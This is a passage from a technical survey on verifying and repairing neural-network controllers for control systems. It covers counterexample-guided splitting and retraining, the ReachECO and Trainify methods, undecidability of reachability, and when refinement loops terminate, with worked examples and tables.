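CLIPPER chooses splits with a rule called MUNI, which uses gradients to calculate how strongly the final bound depends on each state and neuron. It splits wherever this dependence is greatest, usually at the middle of the range. CLIPPER stops searching if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the trajectories it tried do not affect the next split.

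As the paper describes it, the score also leaves out the size of the error in each term. Suppose the bound changes by 5 for each unit of error in one term and by 1 for each unit in another, so MUNI would refine the first. If the first term is off by 0.01 at a spurious counterexample and the second by 0.5, they contribute 0.05 and 0.5 to the false violation, so refining the second is more likely to remove it. A score like the one DRG-BaB uses for neurons would account for the size of these errors. Akinwande and colleagues leave better splitting rules to future work.

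The documentation for the other tools doesn't describe any use of failing trajectories to choose splits either:

- **CORA** simulates before it starts splitting. For one class of nonlinear systems, its manual describes splitting a reachable set when the error from linearising the plant exceeds a limit set by the user. By default there is no limit, so no splitting takes place.
- **JuliaReach** and **immrax** use grids that their developers set for each benchmark.
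- **CROWN-Reach** has a branch-and-bound procedure, but the competition report gives only the fixed grids and doesn't connect them to the falsifier. Its developers have not yet published a full description of the algorithm, so its code may do more than the report describes.

The descriptions of the CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach workflows have hardly changed since the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). That year's competition also included GoTube, which gives statistical guarantees. It starts with a quick run at low confidence and spends more time only if the result is a proof. If the result is a failure or unknown, it stops, and like the other tools, it makes no other use of the failure.

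CORA's simulator has an option to grow a branching tree of trajectories, using a previously computed reachable set to guide where the tree spreads. This could help find trajectories near the edge of the set, but the manual describes no option for using those trajectories to decide where to refine the set.

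## Changing the controller when a counterexample appears

The methods described so far try to determine whether a fixed controller is safe. If a check fails and developers can still alter the controller, they can change its behavior near the counterexample and check again. This can produce a proof where refinement alone doesn't, but the proof applies to the new controller, not the original.

### Retraining on failing trajectories

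Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training of Neural Networks*, trained small networks to steer a car or a quadrotor along a path. The vehicle must stay within a fixed distance of the path until it reaches a target region. The networks learn from a model-predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem before each command. This teacher is reliable but needs a lot of computing time. The training loop works as follows:

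1. Ask the teacher for its command in 200 states for the car, or 100 for the quadrotor, and train a network to reproduce these commands.
2. Search for trajectories on which the network lets the vehicle stray too far from the path or head the wrong way.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in the states along these trajectories, and keep the states where its command differs clearly from the network's.
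4. Add 100 of these examples for the car, or 50 for the quadrotor, and train again on the old and new data together. Training only on failures could spoil behaviour that was already correct.
5. Stop when the search finds no failure within its budget, or give up after 25 rounds.

The search in step 2 simulates a trajectory from a random start and finds the point where it comes closest to violating the specification. It then shifts the start in the direction that pushes this point outwards. NExG trains a separate network to estimate that direction, but Clavière and colleagues calculate it from the equations of the vehicle and the controller. If the matrix K_j gives the effect of a small change in the starting state on the state at step j, then

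K_{j+1} = [I + τ(∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂u/∂x)] · K_j, with K₀ = I.

Here τ is the time between commands, f describes the vehicle's motion, and ∂u/∂x is the slope of the network.

The loop succeeded on 44 of 50 tasks, 20 of 25 for the car and 24 of 25 for the quadrotor. Forty of the 44 took at most five rounds. Six needed only one round, so their first networks probably passed without any counterexamples.

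Success here means only that the search found no failures. In a separate test on 23 networks saved during training, the gradient-based search found failures in 22. 250 random simulations found failures in only five, but these included the one network where the gradient-based search had found none. A loop that relied on the gradient-based search alone would have accepted that faulty controller. Clavière and colleagues leave formal verification to future work, so none of the 44 controllers has a safety proof.

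*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) trains the controller together with a certificate, a function of the state that must satisfy certain conditions at every step. If the conditions hold everywhere, the system is safe, and the verifier Marabou can check them one step at a time. When Marabou finds a counterexample, a state that breaks a condition, the method adds nearby states to the training data and retrains both the controller and the certificate. This repeats until Marabou proves that no counterexamples remain. A condition may fail because of the certificate rather than the controller, so the method can retrain a controller that was already safe.

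Retraining doesn't need the worst counterexample. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) compares verifiers that stop at the first violation with those that look for the largest one. On collision-avoidance and digit-recognition networks, stopping at the first violation consistently made the whole repair faster, although using the largest violations often led to fewer repair rounds.

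### Training on boxes and splitting them

In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues change the abstraction and the controller together. They divide the state space into boxes and give the network the lower and upper bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore gives the same command everywhere in a box, and the verifier never has to bound the network's output. (*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) had already trained and verified controllers in this way, but without using counterexamples.) Each round has four steps:

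1. Train the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in simulation.
2. For each box the system may reach, compute a range that contains every possible next state, and draw an arrow to every box that this range overlaps.
3. Use a model checker to test the specification on the resulting graph.
4. If the specification fails, halve the boxes where it fails and return to step 1.

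One of the test systems is a car that must build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. For a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02, suppose the network's command is 0.001. The next position is the old position plus the speed, so it is between 0 and 0.22. The next speed is v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p), which is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives a different speed range, apparently because of a sign error.) If the specification that the car eventually passes position 0.45 fails at this box, Trainify splits the box at position 0.1. It doesn't split the speed range because the specification involves only position.

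Jin and colleagues find these ranges with a general numerical optimiser. As with the coarse method for hybrid systems, the proof is sound only if the optimiser finds the true extremes.

Trainify doesn't check whether a counterexample is real. The failing box may contain only states that the system can't reach, and finding out would require a concrete starting state, which the abstraction hides. Trainify splits the box and retrains anyway, which takes extra rounds.

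The experiments covered six systems: the car in the valley, a pendulum, a cart-pole, two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2, and a cart with a rotating weight. Varying the network sizes and specifications gave 16 cases, and Trainify proved all of them. For networks of the same sizes trained in the ordinary way, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 proved eight cases, was inconclusive on two and did not support the other six. Simulations settled both inconclusive cases by finding violations.

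Trainify had a small effect on reward. Compared with ordinary training, its reward was higher for four of the ten networks, equal for four and lower for two. Both lower rewards were on B2, where they were −29 instead of −26 and −27 instead of −24.

Jin and colleagues report only the average time per round, not how many refinements Trainify made. Verification averaged about a second per round for the pendulum and 54 minutes for the cart-pole. The total time is therefore unknown, as is how much of the success came from splitting boxes rather than from further training.

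A later comparison, in Yang, Zheng and Chen's *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), was less favourable to Trainify. It trained seven networks on the same six systems, with partly different specifications. Trainify, with its original settings, met the specification in three of the seven cases, the same three in which ordinary training succeeded. The paper explains that splitting a box lets the network act differently in each half but does not teach it which actions to avoid. Reintrainer, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to the reward that grows with the size of the violation, and all seven of its networks passed verification. Trainify is supposed to continue until its own check succeeds, so its failures may mean that the runs ended early or checked something else.

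### Turning a failed proof into a constraint

Retraining adjusts weights that affect the network's behaviour everywhere, so fixing one failure can cause another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReachECO, a method for controllers that, like Trainify's, give one command per cell of a fixed grid. ReachECO changes the command in selected cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. The controllers in the paper's experiments are trained by gradient descent but can run as circuits made of small lookup tables.

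Changing the last command before a failure may not be enough, because a car can already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO therefore works backwards from the failure:

1. Compute the reachable set one step at a time as a collection of boxes, each inside a single grid cell.
2. If the computed motion from a box touches the unsafe set, look for another command that keeps the box safe for one step.
3. If no command works, go back to the box it came from and look for commands that keep that earlier box safe for two steps. Continue backwards, adding a step each time, until a safe choice exists.
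4. Store every choice that worked as a constraint on the controller.
5. Use a constraint solver to choose one command per cell that satisfies all the constraints together, preferably close to the original commands. If the constraints conflict, go further back.
6. Change the controller, then verify again from the earliest step that the change affects.

Suppose a car is 3 metres from a wall and moves 2 metres per step. Braking reduces its speed by 1 before it moves. The original controller never brakes, so the car is 1 metre away after one step and hits the wall on the second. Braking at 1 metre is too late, because the car still moves 1 metre and touches the wall. ReachECO goes back to the start, where braking leaves the car 2 metres away at speed 1. From there it can brake or coast safely for one more step, so the constraint requires braking at the start and allows either command next.

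The solver keeps the original command, coasting, for the second step. Verification then finds a new failure, in which the car coasts to 1 metre and then into the wall. This time, braking at 1 metre stops the car in time because its speed is 1. The repair has changed the command in two states.

ReachECO also records the state 1 metre away at speed 2 as lost, because every available command leads to a crash. Later searches treat reaching a lost state as a failure, so they don't explore the steps after it.

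If ReachECO gets back to the starting set without finding a safe choice, it returns "unknown". A safe controller may still exist, because the search considers only certain commands and relies on over-approximations of the plant.

### What the repairs changed

Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on a cruise-control problem with two state variables, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. They trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they never crash, however long they run. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carry a large penalty.

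The table compares ReachECO with other methods for repairing controllers for this problem. Some methods received the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and others received only the information that a crash is unsafe.

| Method | Knew the lost states | Time | States with a new command | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| BBReach and retraining | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
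| NCubeV and retraining | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
| NCubeV and local patches | Yes | 88 s | 1% | No |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| STLGym | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

The method in the BBReach row is adapted from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021). It retrains a network on the regions where it fails, then verifies it again. The local patches changed the fewest states, but NCubeV can't verify a network with such patches. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the NCubeV and STLGym rows use ReLU networks, and the ReLU network that received the patches was safer to begin with than most of the controllers ReachECO repaired.

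ReachECO was fast enough here without the lost states only because full braking is an obvious emergency action. On a smaller starting set, it took 29 seconds when it had to choose among 11 commands, and 163 seconds when it also didn't record lost states. The larger problem in the table was infeasible with 11 commands.

The second test was spacecraft docking, with a larger starting region than in the ARCH-COMP version, which no tool could settle. ReachECO produced proofs for three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. These controllers are different from the competition's, so the competition problem remains open. The third test, Car2D, is a modified version of the navigation benchmark. Its controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachable set touched the unsafe set at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells and completed the proof in 42 seconds.

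### Was the original controller safe?

A repair method can succeed without checking whether its counterexample was real. In the earlier system x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5·ReLU(x_t), starting states lie between 0 and 1 and the unsafe set begins at 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for the next state, although its true maximum is 0.5. If a repair makes the controller output 1 throughout the cell, the next state is x_t − 0.5, which interval arithmetic correctly bounds between −0.5 and 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

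The original controller was also safe, and the repair made the behaviour worse in one respect. A state at 0 used to stay there, but the new controller moves it to −0.5.

The methods differ in what they accept as a counterexample and in whether they verify the result.

| Method | Counterexample | Can it be spurious? | Final controller verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided training | Simulated failing trajectory | No, apart from numerical error | No |
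| Training with a certificate | State that breaks a condition | Yes, if the certificate is wrong | Yes |
| Trainify | Box where the specification fails | Yes | Yes, with a new graph each round |
| ReachECO | Box whose computed motion is unsafe | Yes | Yes, from the earliest affected step |

ReachECO rules out some spurious counterexamples. It bounds the plant's motion between two commands in 10 time segments, and if the result touches the unsafe set, it repeats the calculation with 100 segments before accepting the failure. To save time, it also merges boxes that fall in the same cell, which can add states that none of the original boxes contained. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it keeps the controller unchanged and stops merging at that point. Some over-approximation of the plant's motion can remain after both checks, and the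 repair procedure doesn't simulate from the failing box to test whether the failure is real.

ReachECO's experiments leave the safety of two of the nine original controllers undecided. Simulations had already found failures in six of the originals, all five cruise controllers and one docking controller. ReachECO proved a second docking controller safe without changing any cells. The two undecided cases are the third docking controller, which needed changes to five cells, and the Car2D controller. Both passed every simulation from their starting sets, but neither original has been proved safe.

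For Car2D, Kresse and colleagues say that the changed cells may correspond either to rare failures or to an over-approximation that is too loose. A thousand safe runs can't rule out rare failures, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The distinction matters if the original controller is already in use and someone needs to know whether it is dangerous, but not to a developer who can install the repaired one. Tracing the box where the proof failed back three steps at least narrows the search to a small set of starting states to simulate from or split.

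## When the refinement loop is guaranteed to end

Simulating from those starting states, or splitting them further, might settle whether the original Car2D controller was safe, but the process might also never end. The loop for planning policies always ends because it has only finitely many states to separate. When states are real-valued, guaranteeing that the loop ends requires other conditions, and some systems meet none of them.

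### No algorithm settles every controller

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every neural network control system whether it can reach an unsafe state. This holds even if the network has only ReLUs and the plant's next state is just the network's output.

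The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is zero, or jump to another line if it is zero. Simple as these machines are, no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it will ever reach its last instruction, STOP. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that carries out one instruction per time step:

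1. The system's state consists of three numbers, the current line and the two counters.
2. For each line ℓ, a few ReLUs test whether the machine is on that line. If h = ReLU(line − ℓ + 1), then ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)) is 1 on line ℓ and 0 on every other line.
3. Another group of neurons uses this value as a switch. To add 1 to a counter, for example, the network adds the switch's value to it, so nothing changes when the machine is on a different line.
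4. The plant makes the network's output the new state, and the next step begins.

The unsafe set contains every state on the STOP line, so the system is unsafe exactly when the two-counter machine stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given control system is safe could therefore also decide whether any given two-counter machine stops, which is impossible.

Suppose line 0 of a machine adds 1 to counter A, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if counter B is zero, and line 2 is STOP. B starts at zero and nothing changes it, so the machine alternates between lines 0 and 1 forever. We can see this from the program, but a simulation only shows A growing, and a verifier that computes one step at a time never finishes.

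These networks need only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, although the layers get wider as the program gets longer. There is only one starting state, and every value is a whole number, so simulation is exact. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing how long to keep simulating, rather than from splitting or approximation error.

### What a time limit changes

With a limit of 50 steps, simulating the machine for 50 steps is enough. A box of starting states takes more work, but a ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite number of polyhedra. If the plant does too, a verifier can compute the exact reachable set at every step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that verification with a time limit is decidable for piecewise-linear systems, even with several controllers that have memory. The paper's exact method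 writes each step as linear inequalities in which some variables must be integers, and passes these to a standard solver.

When there is no time limit, Schilling and Zimmermann check whether the system can fail after zero steps, then one, then two, and so on. This check eventually finds a failure if one exists but runs forever if the system is safe, so the problem is called semi-decidable. Their theorem covers plants, starting sets and unsafe sets that a certain type of automaton can describe by reading real numbers digit by digit. Plants that switch between linear modes qualify if their coefficients are rational, and such plants can model adaptive cruise control.

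A verifier can still prove some systems safe for unlimited time by finding an invariant. An invariant is a set of states that includes all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, and that no step can leave. In the example machine, the states with B = 0 on line 0 or 1 form an invariant. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants as part of their method, and ReachECO's cruise-control proofs also cover unlimited time. Because the problem is undecidable, no such search can succeed for every safe system.

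A time limit isn't enough to guarantee that the loop ends if the plant is nonlinear. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the reachability problem is then undecidable whatever the controller, and gives this as the reason for computing over-approximations. Sigmoid and tanh neurons cause difficulties even without a plant. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), whether verification of networks with these neurons is decidable is equivalent to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski, which was still open when the paper appeared.

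### How the margin sets the number of cells

Over-approximations can still verify many of these systems, and the margin largely determines how finely the cells must be split. In the earlier system x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5·ReLU(x_t), the upper bound from interval arithmetic is too high by half the cell's width. If the margin is m, so that the unsafe set begins at 0.5 + m, the top cell (the one next to x = 1) must be narrower than 2m.

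Halving a cell n times gives a width of 2^−n. Dividing the whole starting set into cells of that width produces 2^n cells, while splitting only the cell that fails the check produces n + 1. The other n cells need no further splitting because each has an upper bound of exactly 0.5, which passes the check.

| Unsafe set begins at | Margin | Halvings needed | Equal cells | Cells if only the failing one is split |
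|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 6 | 64 | 7 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 0.5001 | 0.0001 | 13 | 8,192 | 14 |

Now suppose every state above 0.5 is unsafe, but 0.5 itself is allowed. The system is still safe, with a margin of zero. The top cell's bound is above 0.5 for any positive width, so no finite number of splits completes the proof. After ten halvings, the verifier has proved 99.9% of the starting set safe, but one cell next to x = 1 always remains unproved.

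The linear relaxation from the first section gives exact bounds here, so it proves the system safe without any splitting. But in a larger network, unstable neurons usually leave some excess in every cell, so linear relaxations can also fail when the margin is zero.

### When splitting must succeed

Splitting is certain to end in a proof under these conditions:

- The bounds converge, meaning that their excess over the whole run shrinks to zero as the starting cells shrink.
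- Every trajectory stays clear of the unsafe set by at least some fixed positive margin.
- The time horizon is limited.

At some cell width, the excess is then smaller than the margin, and the verifier reaches that width after finitely many splits.

Interval bounds on a single network converge because Xiang and colleagues' limit on the excess shrinks in proportion to the cell width. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, proves a similar limit.

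In a closed loop, this widening can happen at every step. In the example, each step can make the interval bound 1.5 times as wide, so a cell of width w can have a bound up to 1.5^T·w wide after T steps. About 5,800 equal cells are enough to keep the bound's width below 0.01 for ten steps, and about 333,000 are enough for 20. For any given number of steps, some cell width is small enough, but this calculation gives no single width that works for every number of steps.

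Bounds that converge at each step separately do not guarantee that the refinement loop ends. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) evaluates the network at the centre of each cell and uses a proved limit on the network's slope to bound the output in the rest of the cell. It splits cells until the error in each bound is below a tolerance ε. When verifying a network on its own, it can stop earlier if the bounds prove the property or a centre point violates it.

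In a test of the closed-loop version on a system with two state variables over five steps, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 increased the number of branches from 1,100 to 8,800. Making the cells of a uniform two-dimensional grid 100 times narrower would multiply their number by 10,000.

However, the method encloses the reachable set in a single rotated box after every step, so the wrapping effect can add excess even if ε is zero. The method can therefore meet its tolerance at every step and still produce a final set that is too loose for a proof. Rerunning it from smaller starting cells would also reduce this excess.

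Disturbances like the one in CLIPPER's unicycle problem can also prevent convergence, because some excess may remain however small the starting cells become.

### When sampling must find a failure

Sampling is certain to find a failure if the starting states that lead to failure fill a region, however small, and the samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every starting state. Random samples do this with probability 1. The midpoints of the cells, which ReluVal tests by default, also do this as long as the verifier keeps splitting every unsettled cell.

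The guarantee depends on the order in which the verifier splits cells. Suppose one corner of the starting set has a margin of zero and another contains real failures. A verifier that always splits the newest cell could keep halving the first corner forever without testing the second. Splitting the widest cell first avoids this.

The guarantee also depends on whether the unsafe set includes its boundary. Suppose that the starting set is a closed box, the horizon is limited, and later states depend continuously on the starting state. If the unsafe set includes its boundary, as in "0.51 or more", every safe system has a positive margin, but an unsafe system may fail from only a single starting state. If the unsafe set excludes its boundary, as in "more than 0.5", every unsafe system fails from a whole region of starting states, but a safe system can have a margin of zero.

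The table applies this to the example, again with interval bounds.

| Unsafe states | True answer | Splitting | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 or more | Safe, margin 0.01 | Proof with 7 cells | Nothing to find |
| More than 0.5 | Safe, margin 0 | Never ends | Nothing to find |
| 0.5 or more | Unsafe, but only from x = 1 | Never ends | Probability 0 of finding it |
| 0.45 or more | Unsafe from 0.9 upwards | Never ends | 10% chance per sample |

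Neither guarantee covers the two middle rows. Simulating from the ends of the starting set would settle the third row, and exact methods for piecewise-linear systems would settle both rows.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, avoid such borderline cases by requiring users to write any claim that the system can reach some set with strict inequalities, so that the claim stays true under small enough changes. This rules out conditions such as −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0. They argue that the difference between x > 0 and x ≥ 0 has no practical importance for physical systems.

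They prove that every true claim of this kind about a hybrid system with polynomial differential equations has a proof, even when the claim sets no time limit. If the set is the unsafe set, the proof confirms a failure. The theorem gives no matching guarantee for safe systems over unlimited time, which is consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's result. For safety within a time limit, *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that a search for proofs always settles robust properties of differential equations. However, the user may not know in advance whether a property is robust, because establishing robustness can be as hard as establishing safety.

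Splitting and sampling both take much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the failing starts cover a tenth of the range in every dimension. In one dimension, 29 random samples have a 95% chance of including a failing start. In six dimensions, only one start in a million fails, and reaching the same 95% chance takes about three million samples.

The number of equal cells also grows exponentially, as in the earlier covering calculation, although selective splitting can avoid much of this work. But the reachability problem is NP-complete even for one evaluation of a ReLU network, so the work will probably always grow exponentially in some cases.

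### What an early stop allows the user to conclude

In practice, verifiers stop at a limit set by the user. If time runs out, the cells already proved safe remain safe, but the timeout doesn't show whether the others are safe. ReluVal also limits the number of refinement rounds and returns "timeout" when it reaches that limit.

A minimum cell width can be more informative if the excess at that width has a proved limit. Suppose the unsafe set in the example begins at 0.505 and the verifier stops at a width of 1/64. The top cell's bound is about 0.508, so the check is inconclusive. The excess is at most 0.008, so the true maximum is at least 0.497. The user can conclude that the system is either unsafe or safe with a margin of at most 0.008.

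Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, measure the error during verification. A symbolic zonotope is a formula that keeps the effect of the starting state separate from the approximation error. With one variable, it might be

x = 0.40 + 0.08s + 0.03e.

Here s and e both lie between −1 and 1, where s is the position of the starting state within its cell and e represents the error. If x must stay at or below 0.5, the upper bound of 0.51 is too high and the check is inconclusive. The algorithm normally responds by splitting the starting variable that most influences the result. It can optionally stop once the error terms are smaller than a tolerance, and the property then counts as "unsatisfied up to the accuracy tolerance".

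The system may still be safe. The trajectory from s = 1 ends between 0.45 and 0.51, so the user can conclude that the margin is at most 0.05, but not that it is negative. With a limit of 0.44, the same formula would prove a failure from s = 1, whatever the value of e. The user can therefore also use the formula to help choose which starting state to simulate next.

Trapiello and colleagues measure error as the square root of the sum of the squared error coefficients. With 200 error terms, a value of 0.01 still allows a total error of up to 0.14 in one direction. The conclusion would be clearer if the tolerance applied to the error in the quantity that the specification limits.

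In the experiments on specifications, splitting continued until the proof succeeded, so they don't test this stopping rule. Tightening the limit on a robot arm's position from 1.75 to 1.1 raised the number of splits from 5 to 10. For the four tightest limits, the number of splits was at most one more than the minimum needed. The method could not prove a discrete-time double pendulum safe without splitting, but it succeeded with 19 splits in about five seconds.

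*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) makes the tolerance part of the problem definition. Its procedure always returns one of two answers if the time, the number of mode switches and the range of states are all limited. "Safe" means that the exact system is safe within those limits. "δ-unsafe" means that the system could reach the unsafe set within them if every condition in its description were loosened by δ. When both are true, either answer is correct. *Verisig* (2018) applies this idea to sigmoid networks by rewriting each network as a hybrid system.

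In the ReLU example with a limit of 0.51, loosening the conditions extends the starting set to 1 + δ, allows an error of δ in the update and lowers the limit to 0.51 − δ. The largest next state becomes 0.5 + 1.5δ, which is below the lowered limit if δ is less than 0.004, so "safe" is then the only correct answer. If the limit is 0.5 instead, both answers are correct for any positive δ. The procedure still ends, but it may return "δ-unsafe" for a system that is safe.

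A loop that is guaranteed to end can also take too long to be useful. The worst-case running time of this analysis is exponential, and Gao and colleagues report that their tool, dReach, did not finish in a reasonable time on a system with three variables that Flow* handled efficiently. They attribute this to the package that encloses the solutions of the differential equations, and dReach could use a different one.
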